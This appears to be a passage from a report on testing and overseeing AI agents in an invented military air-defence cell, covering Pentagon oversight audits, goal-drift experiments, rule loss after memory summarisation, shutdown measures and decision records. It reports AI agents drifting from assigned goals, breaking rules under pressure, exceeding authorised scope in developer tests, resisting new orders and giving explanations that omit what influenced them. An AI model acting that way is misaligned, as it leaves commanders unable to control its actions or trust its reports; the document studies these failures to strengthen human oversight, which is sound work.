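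Some variety may be harmless or even useful, since a varied defence is harder to predict. It becomes dangerous when two headquarters each assume the other has the same plan. If the cell's agent proposes guarding the north in 60 runs out of 100 and the south in 40, a neighbouring cell with the same agent and picture could easily choose the same side and leave the other open.

Run-to-run variation also makes it hard to tell whether a change has improved anything. Suppose a new way of dividing work among agents raises the number of successful raids from 80 in 100 to 84. The standard error of that difference is about 5 percentage points, so the improvement could well be random. Testers would need roughly 1,400 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent coordination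 designs were smaller than the designs' own run-to-run noise.

When several agents share a task, the combined plan may fail even if each agent does its part well. In one of Richard and colleagues' cases, separate agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid on its own, but the three assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces. Tests of the individual agents cannot reveal the conflict, because it arises only when another agent combines the plans. Officers who once coordinated such plans in person might have noticed the mismatch, but that check disappears when an agent takes over their role.

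In the invented cell, one agent might schedule radar maintenance for 05:00 because it expects no raid before 05:30, while another keeps interceptors on the ground because it expects full radar coverage. The cell could require each agent to enter its assumptions about times, positions and available equipment in fixed fields, so that a simple program could compare them. The program would catch conflicting entries but not an assumption that both agents left out.

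A system may be unsafe even if each of its agents is safe alone. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), cited by Richard and colleagues, a malicious user got unsafe results less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The pair was not designed for a headquarters, so the percentages do not transfer to one, but they are a good reason for testers to attack the assembled system as well as each agent.

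The number of possible arrangements makes a system of agents hard to test, since ten design choices with two settings each give 1,024. Testers can cover every pair of settings with as few as six well-chosen arrangements. But those six tests can easily miss a fault that requires three particular settings at once. Richard and colleagues also warn that nobody has validated the assumption that simple interactions cause most faults in systems of agents.

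Richard and colleagues suggest planting faults at the points where one agent hands work to another and tracking how far each fault spreads. Testers could choose the faults using Cemri and colleagues' published list of 14 ways groups of agents fail. An independent checking agent at each handover could catch malformed messages, but it would probably pass a well-formed message that contains a wrong position. Richard and colleagues would also reopen the assurance case whenever an agent joins or leaves, since a certificate for the new agent is not evidence about the group.

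### Testing the whole team

Richard and colleagues did not assess whether people can supervise these systems, and they call this the largest remaining gap. Methods from other areas of human-factors research, including the planted-error tests and timed vetoes described earlier, can fill part of it. The cell could combine these methods in an exercise that stress-tests the agent, both officers and their procedures.

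| Condition | What the exercise staff do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tempo | Send 60 recommendations an hour in bursts, with normal radio traffic | How many decisions arrive before the intervention window closes |
| Deception | Fly attackers at 190 metres per second, just under the speed in the standing order, and add a false entry to the flight list | Who notices, and after how long |
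| Lost communications | Cut the link for five minutes | Whether launch authority ends after three, and what the officers think the agent did meanwhile |
| Tired operators | Run raids of equal difficulty in the first and last hours of a night shift | Changes in errors caught, sound advice refused and checking time |
| Planted faults | Freeze one radar feed so that old positions look current | Time to notice, to understand and to stop a launch |

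Staff can measure the officers' awareness by pausing the exercise without warning, blanking the screens and asking a few questions, such as where the nearest unidentified aircraft is, which sector has no radar coverage and what the agent will do next. They then compare the answers with the recording. Human-factors researchers have used this method for decades. A pause gives tired officers a rest and interrupts the tempo, so the cell should time its vetoes in separate runs.

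The cell should test the agent alone before testing it with its supervisors. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether operators trust a system the right amount without first measuring how well it performs. For example, officers who reject a fifth of the agent's launch proposals trust it about the right amount if a fifth are wrong, but too little if nearly all are sound.

The same crews should also fight comparable raids without the agent, and half of them should do so first, so that practice does not count in the agent's favour. The commander needs to know whether the team defends the airfield better with the agent than without it, while harming no more friendly aircraft. An agent with excellent scores could fail this test if its output distracts the officers from the radio.

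Exercises with real people are expensive, and a small number cannot prove that a disaster is rare. If the cell ran 20 independent raids and lost no friendly aircraft, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent of raids. Whole-team exercises are better for learning how the team fails and how long its people take to respond. Thousands of simulated runs can provide estimates of the agent's own error rates, and the assurance case has to connect these estimates to the exercise results.

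### Ten Pentagon projects and the state of its test staff

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its own safeguards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers selected AI uses, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

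GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one project. The yardstick was the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The answers were mixed:

| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
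| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 said that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The six offices that found risks had at least looked for them, so they are not necessarily the worrying ones. The four that found none may have safe projects or may not have searched hard. The three "don't know" answers matter more for agents, because agents change and their test results go out of date. However, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, that some projects were at an early stage. She also noted that the tenets are in a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

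GAO acknowledges that the ten projects cannot represent all 378. The survey asked about safeguards, not performance, so it does not show whether any of the ten systems works. Respondents described two obstacles that would directly weaken an assurance case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the report, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Testers who do not know what data a model was trained on will find it harder to argue that their test scenarios were new to it.

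The department's digital and AI office issued a framework in 2024 for testing AI within larger systems, which Richard and colleagues cite on behaviour that testers cannot trace to any one component. The department's general test policies are less up to date. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found them not fully consistent with four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, using digital replicas, and gathering users' feedback as the design changes. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations. LawAI, a legal research group, lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the notable provisions of Congress's 2026 defence act.

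The Pentagon's staffing for this work appears to be in a worse state than its guidance. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the division that promotes Responsible AI, whose job includes rigorous testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for Responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A council in which the services could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, but it had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

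The independent office that oversees operational testing has shrunk too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active projects on a fast-track acquisition route, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to sidestep legally required tests. These numbers cover weapons programmes in general, and a smaller office might still choose the 15 that matter most. But the Senate committee's text would also make the office responsible for checking autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries, which requires staff.

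### Fielding early and learning in use

Hegseth has argued for accepting more risk. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, which KJZZ quotes, he called military AI a race in which the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This view has serious arguments behind it. A test range cannot reproduce a real enemy, and Richard and colleagues themselves conclude that some evidence about agents can be gathered only once they are in service. Delay also harms people, because if the cell's agent would stop one extra bomber a month, six more months of testing would let six through.

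Owen Daniels of CSET sees safeguards and speed as compatible. He told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, operators learn through testing and training where a system stops working, and without that knowledge they cannot exercise real judgement over it. Fielding an agent six months early may also save no time if officers distrust it after its first bad mistake.

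Learning from an agent in use also requires someone to monitor it and record the results. Three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their project's outputs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had to urge federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. A cell that fields an agent early without keeping records takes the risk but gains little of the knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

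How quickly a cell can learn depends on the function. If the hypothetical agent moves a radar 40 times an hour, the cell will have 300 moves to examine after seven and a half hours, and an officer can usually reverse a bad one. If the cell launches five interceptors a month, it will need five years to collect 300 launches, and one mistake may kill a crew. It is therefore reasonable to field the agent early for radars, provided the cell keeps records and watches for gaps, but experience with launches accumulates too slowly to replace testing.

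The cell can begin to learn about launches by running the agent silently during real operations. The agent records what it would have proposed, the officers defend the airfield without seeing those proposals, and staff later compare the proposals with what the officers did. This tests the agent against a real enemy without risking a crew on an untested recommendation. It does not show how the officers would respond to the agent's advice, so the cell would still need the whole-team exercise before letting them act on it.

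## Noticing changed behaviour and taking back control

Suppose the officers in the invented air-defence cell have finished the silent trial and now act on the agent's proposals. A month later, the agent has new memories, the enemy has learned from several raids, and one of the two officers is new. If the proposals start to look odd, the officers need to find out what has changed. They may also have to take work away from the agent without leaving the airfield undefended.

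### Where a change can come from

| Source of change | Example in the cell | Do version records show it? |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions or enemy deception | Attackers start flying slowly, like transports | No |
| Accumulated memory | After a drone raid from the north, the agent treats every slow track from there as hostile | No |
| Altered tools or prompts | An engineer adds a data feed or rewrites the agent's instructions | Only if somebody declares it |
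| Retraining | The supplier replaces the model with a newer version | Only if the supplier declares it |
| Shifted goal | The agent starts saving interceptors instead of protecting the runway | No |

Version control records a system's model, software and settings, but usually not what the agent has stored in memory. The system's behaviour can therefore change while its version record stays the same. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences along with the observations behind them, without marking which is which. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a retest. Freezing the memory would keep the system as it was tested, but the relieving officer would lose the up-to-date picture the agent is meant to provide.

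*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways an agent's memory can go wrong. Repeated summarising can gradually lose facts, a clumsy workaround can become a habit, and accumulated biases can make the agent drift from its instructions.

A shifted goal is the hardest change to recognise because useful adaptation can look the same. Suppose the cell's agent stops proposing launches at aircraft heading for the fuel depot. It may have read a report of a second wave and be saving interceptors for the runway, as the standing order requires. Or it may have misread "protect the runway before the fuel depot" as "ignore the depot". The officers see the same proposals in both cases. Richard and colleagues point out that in a larger headquarters, one such change of priority makes subordinate levels reassign their own units, which spreads the uncertainty.

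Staff can sometimes tell the two causes apart by replaying the situation without the report. If the agent goes back to defending the depot, the report probably caused the change. Otherwise, a misreading is more likely.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had one goal, such as maximising profit, while messages from investors and staff pressed it towards another, such as cutting emissions. They scored each agent's drift from 0, meaning it invested as it did without pressure, to 1, meaning it departed completely from that behaviour. When the instructions only stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with cutting emissions as the goal. Firmly telling the agents to pursue only their assigned goal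 reduced the drift considerably.

Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, many carried on in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a simulated emergency room, the effect depended heavily on the setting. A cell that replaces its model but keeps the old memory could therefore pass the old model's habits on to the new one.

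Menon and colleagues also changed some agents' goals partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while a version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually adopted it. A commander who issues a new order during an operation should therefore check that the agent's behaviour has changed too.

Much of the drift in both studies was failure to act. Arike and colleagues measured more drift through inaction than through action, and several of Menon's models invested new money correctly but never sold the old shares. In the cell, a monitor that checks only for forbidden launches would miss the agent's failure to turn a radar back to the south.

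In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule and 12 tasks, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. In one setting, the rule put speed ahead of a security check. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth task, while two other models mostly kept to it. A test of only three or four tasks could have missed most of this change. GPT-5 mini moved towards security, which its training probably favours, so a drifting agent may appear to be acting responsibly.

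None of these experiments involved a military agent, and the pressure in them was heavier and more one-sided than most agents are likely to meet. Agents in a wartime headquarters may be an exception, since an enemy has good reason to apply such pressure. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that, over long service, completed tasks will fall by 42 per cent and agents will need 3.2 times as many human interventions. These figures come from a simulation, so they can't be used to predict how often a fielded agent will need help.

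### How an agent can lose its orders

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history grows too long, software replaces the older part with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models still follow standing rules after this happens. Seven models each received a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later a request that would break it. With the full history in view, no model broke the rule. After one round of summarising, the same models carried out the forbidden request in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent when they had never received the rule.

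The summaries had often left the rule out. A check of summaries from five of the models found no violations where the summary kept the rule, and violations in 38 per cent of cases where it did not. Violation rates ranged from zero for one model to 59 per cent for two others, and depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which one acted on it. Chen used short summaries, which make the problem worse. The problem was worst for rules specific to one organisation, because models refuse many plainly harmful requests even without a rule.

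"Do not use the last two interceptors without approval" is a rule of that vulnerable kind, because a model would not learn it from its general training. Chen found no loss when a rule was kept in the protected instructions, which the software never summarises. Reinserting the rule after every summary also brought violations back to zero in the main test, but not in every harder test. The cell should do both, and have the run-time monitor enforce the hard limits.

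Irrelevant memories can also make an agent's choices worse. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as impatience, and then a professional task. The models moved between 38 and 83 per cent of the critical settings in a worse direction, such as choosing a quick check over a thorough one, compared with 5 to 12 per cent when the memories were neutral. The researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these are worst cases. Still, an agent that remembers an officer complaining about slow sensors might start to skip them.

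Wiping an agent's memory is not a general fix, because memory also keeps the agent on task. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes how a stored high-level goal counteracts an agent's tendency to take steps that make sense only locally. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent playing a computer game always abandoned its plan when it had no external list of commitments, and never did when it had one. That result is based on two or three runs per condition.

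Staff also can't rely on how full an agent's working memory is to judge whether it is failing. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for very long periods. Most runs made money, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with the agent's working memory filling up.

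### Setting a baseline and detecting a departure

The cell can only recognise a change if it knows how much the agent's behaviour normally varies. The testers' repeated runs from one starting point can provide much of this information, provided the testers record the steps as well as the results. The cell's baseline could include how often the agent consults the passive sensor, how long each sector goes unwatched, and how often officers reject the agent's recommendations.

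Suppose officers normally reject 4 per cent of recommendations, and have rejected 9 of the last 100. If nothing had changed and each rejection were independent, the chance of nine or more would be:

P(9 or more out of 100, at 4 per cent each) ≈ 0.02

A result that chance produces only 2 per cent of the time is worth investigating, but it does not mean there is a 98 per cent probability that something has changed. If staff check every batch of 100, they should expect a false alarm about once in 50 batches, or every 83 hours at peak pace. False alarms will be more frequent if they recalculate after each recommendation. The nine rejections may also not be independent, so staff should first check whether they concern nine aircraft or one confusing formation.

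The alarm can also miss a real change. If the true rejection rate had doubled to 8 per cent, a batch of 100 would reach nine rejections only about 41 per cent of the time. Over three batches, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 79 per cent. Officers reject only the errors they notice, so the cell also needs the sensor and coverage figures.

Goal drift is particularly hard to catch while it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it builds up from actions that each look plausible, and that most current methods detect it without correcting it. Checking only whether the agent reached its goal may reveal the drift only after most of the work is done.

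### Did the agent, the enemy or the officers change?

An alarm based on rejections does not identify the cause, but three checks can narrow it down. One uses a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and memory it had when testers examined it.

| Check | If the agent changed | If the enemy changed | If the officers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the rejections with what the aircraft turned out to be | Officers were mostly right | Officers were mostly right | Either, since officers can improve or get worse |
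| Run the same situations through the frozen copy | The copy avoids the errors | The copy makes the same errors | The copy gives much the same proposals |
| Show officers old cases with known answers | They do as well as before | They do as well as before | They do better or worse than before |

If seven of the nine rejections were right, the frozen copy makes none of those seven errors, and the officers perform as usual on old cases, the agent is the most likely cause. The result would be less clear if the enemy's new tactics had prompted the agent to store a new memory, because both the tactics and the agent would have changed. The recording also cannot supply a sensor reading that the frozen copy requests during the replay if the live agent never requested it.

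Staff can then look for which part of the agent is responsible. They might find in the logs that all seven proposals drew on one memory, "slow aircraft from the north are hostile drones", which the agent wrote after a real drone raid. This would not prove that the memory caused the errors. Richard and colleagues describe a further test, in which engineers alter the memory and hold everything else constant. If removing the memory from a copy of the agent restores its earlier proposals, the evidence that it caused the errors is much stronger. The test requires the cell to have recorded where each memory came from when the agent wrote it, which Richard and colleagues say deployed systems seldom do.

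Asking the agent what its goal is takes little effort and is sometimes informative. The models that Arike and colleagues tested tended to state the wrong goal in the runs where they had drifted, so an officer can treat a wrong answer as a warning. But several of the models in Menon's study named the correct goal and still failed to pursue it, so a correct answer offers little reassurance.

### Correcting the agent and setting a new baseline

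Someone with authority now has to decide what the agent should remember. The drone raid really happened, so deleting the entry would lose useful information. The commander could replace it with only what was observed: three drones, their speed, the direction they came from and the date.

The correction also has to reach every copy of the false rule, which by then may be in a summary, another agent's memory and tomorrow's radar plan. Richard and colleagues describe methods for tracing and repairing entries that depend on the rule, but the agents keep acting on the old version until the repair reaches them. In a raid, the cell should stop accepting launch proposals for slow northern aircraft until somebody has checked all the copies.

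Researchers at the US Army's laboratory have proposed that people also correct such systems by guiding them as they learn. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, list the gaps that research would have to close first, including planning in complex, changing situations. Such guidance changes the agent again, so the agent needs new measurements afterwards too.

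After any correction, the old rejection rate of 4 per cent may no longer apply. If officers reject 12 of the next 300 recommendations, the new rate is again 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 7 per cent. Collecting 300 recommendations takes five hours at peak pace.

The cell should keep the frozen copy as a fixed reference even after it sets a new baseline. If the rejection rate rose by half a percentage point a month, it would go from 4 per cent to 10 per cent in a year, but no single month would look alarming to staff who compared it only with the month before.

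### Handing over the watch

An officer coming on duty takes over the previous watch's conclusions, and the agent can make them look more certain than they are. "Track 12 is friendly" may be based on an identification reply, or on a guess the agent made six hours ago and has repeated since. The outgoing officer may remember which, so the handover should take place before that officer leaves.

In the invented cell, the handover screen lists:

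- tracks whose identity rests on inference, with the time of the last real observation
- memories that the agent has added or changed during the watch
- recommendations that officers rejected, with their reasons
- permissions that somebody has altered, and when they lapse
- radar moves and interceptor tasks that are still under way.

The relieving officer picks two of the inferred tracks and traces them back to the raw detections. This takes three minutes at the cell's usual 90 seconds a check, and it begins to give the officer their own understanding of the picture. Checking two tracks is not enough to certify the rest, but if either has no observation behind it, the officers should check every inferred track before completing the handover.

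Operators should not trust an inference more just because it has lasted through several watches. The agent can mark an inference as stale after a set time, perhaps ten minutes for an aircraft's identity and a day for an enemy's habit of attacking from the north. Deleting it automatically would be riskier, because it might be right and operators could lose their only record of an attacker.

### When test evidence expires

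An agent can change without anyone declaring it, so Richard and colleagues want its test evidence to have a named owner and conditions under which it expires. They draw on aviation and nuclear power for the idea that a measured change in behaviour should reopen approval. They also cite the change plans used by the US medical device regulator, under which a maker can get advance approval for a limited range of later changes.

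The cell's evidence for launch proposals might expire after 14 days, or earlier if an alarm proves genuine, the enemy adopts a new tactic, or anybody changes the model, tools or instructions. The 14-day figure is invented, and nobody has established the right one. According to Richard and colleagues, a primary unresolved issue is how much change, and what kind, should prompt a retest, a return to an earlier state or retirement.

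Busy staff will ignore an expiry date unless it has a consequence. When the date passes, the agent in the cell automatically loses its authority to launch without approval, but it can still move radars and propose interceptors. If the date falls during a raid, the commander can extend it once, for two hours, and must record the reason. Staff who know the date in advance can avoid most extensions by retesting the agent on a quiet day beforehand.

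### Five ways to take back control

Officers who distrust the agent need choices between ignoring the problem and switching everything off. These are possible rules for the cell.

| Measure | Who may order it | Unfinished actions | Cost in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Either officer | The agent withdraws pending actions outside the new limits | More decisions join the officers' queue |
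| Pause | Either officer, or the run-time monitor | The agent starts nothing new and the radars return to a fixed search pattern | Attackers at 250 metres per second get 15 kilometres closer every minute |
| Restore an earlier state | The commander, with an engineer | The agent cancels its proposals and rebuilds them from current sensor data | Minutes without the agent, and the loss of true memories as well as false ones |
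| Switch to manual | The commander, or the senior officer present | Officers take over a list of open tracks, radar tasks and interceptors in flight | The cell can handle fewer aircraft |
| Full stop | Either officer | A separate switch cuts the agent's access to radars and launchers, and officers deal with whatever is under way | The cell loses the agent's picture as well as its proposals |

None of these measures can recall an interceptor already in flight. Only the weapon's own controls can do that, if the weapon can be recalled at all, so officers must be able to reach those controls without going through the agent.

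Narrowing permissions is usually the best first response, because it removes the suspect function and keeps the others. If the agent misjudges slow aircraft, the officers can require approval for all launches and let it keep steering radars. But this protects very little if the air picture itself may be wrong, since officers could be approving launches based on false tracks.

Restoring an agent's earlier settings may not restore its earlier behaviour. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 memories, and then restored the original description but kept the memories. In one run, the agent's behaviour stayed nearly as far from the original as it had been before the restoration. The memories are a plausible cause, though the run does not rule out others. The cell should therefore restore the memory together with the settings, then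 re-enter by hand any facts that officers still need, such as the overdue friendly fighter.

A commander must be able to stop an agent completely without its cooperation. In 2026 agents at leading AI developers exceeded their authorised scope during the developers' own tests, and a military commander cannot assume that an agent will always stay within its limits. The shutdown switch should cut the agent's connections to radars and launchers, whether or not the agent obeys a typed order to stop.

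The rules let either officer stop the agent, but only the commander can restore its authority. A mistaken pause can still lead to the loss of the runway. If junior officers expect punishment for every unnecessary pause, they will wait until they are certain and act too late. An enemy may also learn what triggers a pause and provoke one just before an attack, so the run-time monitor should stop only the function that has crossed a limit, and people should decide on any wider stop.

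### Rehearsing manual working

Switching to manual is a real option only if the officers can run the cell without the agent. They need a radar display that does not pass through the agent, a current flight list, a voice link to the launchers and a written division of work. One officer might keep the tracks while the other assigns interceptors. If the only display shows the agent's tracks, officers who switch because they distrust those tracks will still have to work from them.

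The rehearsal should begin with the agent running and a recorded raid already in progress. Officers who know from the start that they will work by hand build up a picture of the raid as it develops, so they avoid the hardest part, which is forming that picture partway through. The instructor plants a fault, lets the officers find it, and disconnects the agent once they order the switch to manual work. Staff record how long the officers take to account for every aircraft, how many they lose track of, and how many they can then handle in an hour.

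Suppose the pair can manage 20 aircraft an hour by hand. The commander then knows that they can handle a small raid manually but not one of 40 aircraft. For large raids, the commander can arrange beforehand for a neighbouring cell to take part of the airspace, or can keep a simpler fixed-rule program ready. Without that number, the commander might switch to manual in a raid that the officers cannot handle.

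Officers should also practise handing control back to the agent. The agent has no data from after the officers took over, and its latest records are of aircraft that have since landed or crashed. It should first run silently in parallel with the officers until its tracks match theirs, then take back control of the radars, and only later resume proposing launches.

A live airfield cannot switch off its defences for practice. Instead, a different pair of officers each week can practise on recorded raids at a separate console while another pair keeps the real watch. This takes staff from a cell that is already short of them. Skipping the drills would save staff time, but the commander would not know how much the emergency measure could handle.

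### When opposing systems react to each other

An agent that behaves exactly as it did in testing can still contribute to a disaster when another automated system responds to it. The best-known example is the American stock market crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered much of the loss within half an hour.

A joint investigation by the US securities and futures regulators found that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In 14 seconds the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. People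 still disagree about the causes, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders they said had contributed.

The futures exchange then automatically paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. American regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast.

Something similar could happen between two air-defence systems. Suppose the cell's agent turns a radar towards the border, the enemy's system takes this as preparation for an attack and moves its aircraft, and the cell's agent responds with more radars and readier interceptors. If each response takes two seconds, 47 can follow in the 95 seconds that an officer needs to stop a launch. If each is 10 per cent stronger than the last, the final one will be about 88 times as strong as the first:

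1.1^47 ≈ 88

If each response is 10 per cent weaker than the last, the exchange dies out. Both commanders therefore need to know whether their systems respond to a provocation with a stronger or weaker one, and they cannot learn this by testing one agent against a fixed script. The cell would have to run its agent in simulation against a second system that reacts to it.

War differs from markets in several ways, some of them reassuring. A military confrontation slows down once it moves from radars and electronic signals to physical forces, because aircraft take minutes to arrive, whereas prices change in milliseconds. Most of the other differences make war more dangerous. An exchange can halt every trader at once, but no authority can pause both sides in a battle, and a side that pauses alone may let its enemy attack unopposed. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the most distorted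 trades that day, but nobody can undo a shootdown. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, and nothing similar limits a growing attack.

Trading halts do not always calm markets. China introduced a halt for its whole stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after critics said investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Two hostile forces that each knew the other's pause rule would have a similar reason to act before a pause began.

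A commander alone can limit how far the agent may respond to an unconfirmed threat. The cell's agent might be allowed to turn any number of radars, but to put no more than two extra interceptors on alert in ten minutes unless an officer agrees. This breaks the chain on one side, and the cell can still defend itself because the limit no longer applies once a second sensor has confirmed an approaching attacker. An enemy who can fool two sensors could still set off the chain.

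## Reviewing decisions and assigning responsibility

Suppose that at 05:12, during a raid, the invented air-defence cell shoots down a civilian air ambulance. The aircraft was flying slowly from the north with a dead transponder. The agent labelled it a hostile drone and proposed a launch, and an officer approved. The commander has to find out how this happened, but people's memories of a busy night are unreliable. The *Vincennes* crew reported that an aircraft was descending towards them, and investigators could correct this because the ship had recorded its altitude.

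### What a record must hold

The cell's record of the air ambulance, which it knew as track 44, might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry for track 44 | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data shown | A copy of the screen: 45 km away, 120 m/s, no identification reply, agent's inference "hostile drone" | What the officer could have known |
| Sources queried | Two radars and the military flight list. The agent had access to civil flight plans but did not query them | Whether the missing fact was within reach |
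| Agent's state and version | Model, instructions, tools and a copy of the memory, with a summary saying that slow aircraft from the north are hostile drones | Whether staff already knew of the fault |
| Options offered and dropped | Offered: launch, call on the emergency frequency, wait 30 seconds. Dropped: telephone civil air traffic control | Whether the officer saw the best choice |
| Officer's action and time | Own reading "unsure". Approved after 22 seconds without opening the raw data | Whether anyone checked the proposal |
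| Limits in force | The standing order, which did not make civil flight plans a compulsory source. Six other recommendations waiting | What the commander had decided beforehand |

The commander had corrected the false rule about slow aircraft earlier, but a copy survived in a summary. The aircraft was more than six minutes from the runway, so the officer had time for a 90-second check. However, the six waiting recommendations would have taken another nine minutes, which probably explains the hurry. Reviewers would think the officer merely careless if the record left out the queue, and would attribute the agent's error to bad luck if it left out the agent's memory.

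The agent must not be able to edit the log. One common safeguard gives each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a later change breaks the sequence. The cell's machines also need synchronised clocks, or reviewers may get the order of events wrong. The log has to keep the agent's outputs as well as its inputs, because rerunning the agent on the same inputs may not produce the same outputs.

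Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that non-technical obstacles such as classification, trade secrets and missing paperwork can also make a system opaque. A cell can fix its own paperwork, but it needs a contract that requires the supplier to preserve each model version and give investigators access to it.

Nobody will read every record. If each takes ten minutes to review, the records from one peak hour will take ten hours. The cell could review every launch and a random sample of the other records, including proposals that officers rejected.

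### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

Investigators could ask the agent why it proposed the launch. It might answer that the aircraft was slow, did not reply and appeared on two radars. All of this is true, but the answer would leave out the memory.

A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a planted hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Those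 models are old and newer ones may explain their answers more fully, but an investigator cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is complete.

An explanation that the agent writes after the event is even weaker evidence than reasoning it logged before the launch, because by then it may know how things turned out. The best evidence comes from rerunning the saved state without the suspect memory, as the cell did after its earlier alarm. If the agent proposes a launch in 92 of 100 runs with the memory and in 11 of 100 without it, the memory accounts for most of the launch proposals, even if the agent never mentions it. Investigators can still use the agent's explanation as a lead, as they would a witness statement.

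### The law on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An honest mistake about a target is not automatically a crime. Whether it is one depends largely on how the attacker came to believe the target's "hostile" label.

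Proportionality requires a forecast of civilian harm. An agent can estimate that harm, but the commander has to know what the estimate includes. An estimate based on an old population map will leave out a school that has opened since.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot use AI to shorten the time for checks and then give lack of time as the reason for skipping them. A commander could reply that speed has military value, since hitting a missile launcher before it fires may save lives, and that the law allows for this. That reply is reasonable for a launcher that is about to move, but much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for years,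 because staff could have checked it long before the attack. In the air-ambulance case, a radio call was feasible in the six minutes available, and the commander already knew that queues during raids discouraged such calls.

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In the *Galić* case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia referred to a "reasonably well-informed person" who makes reasonable use of that information. When the information comes from an agent, a reasonable commander would also consider evidence about the agent, such as its test results and known faults. Even a commander who honestly relied on the system would have a poor defence if an earlier alarm had shown that it misjudges slow aircraft. The standard could also become stricter. If software can easily detect that a target file is out of date,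 a commander may find it hard to defend not using it.

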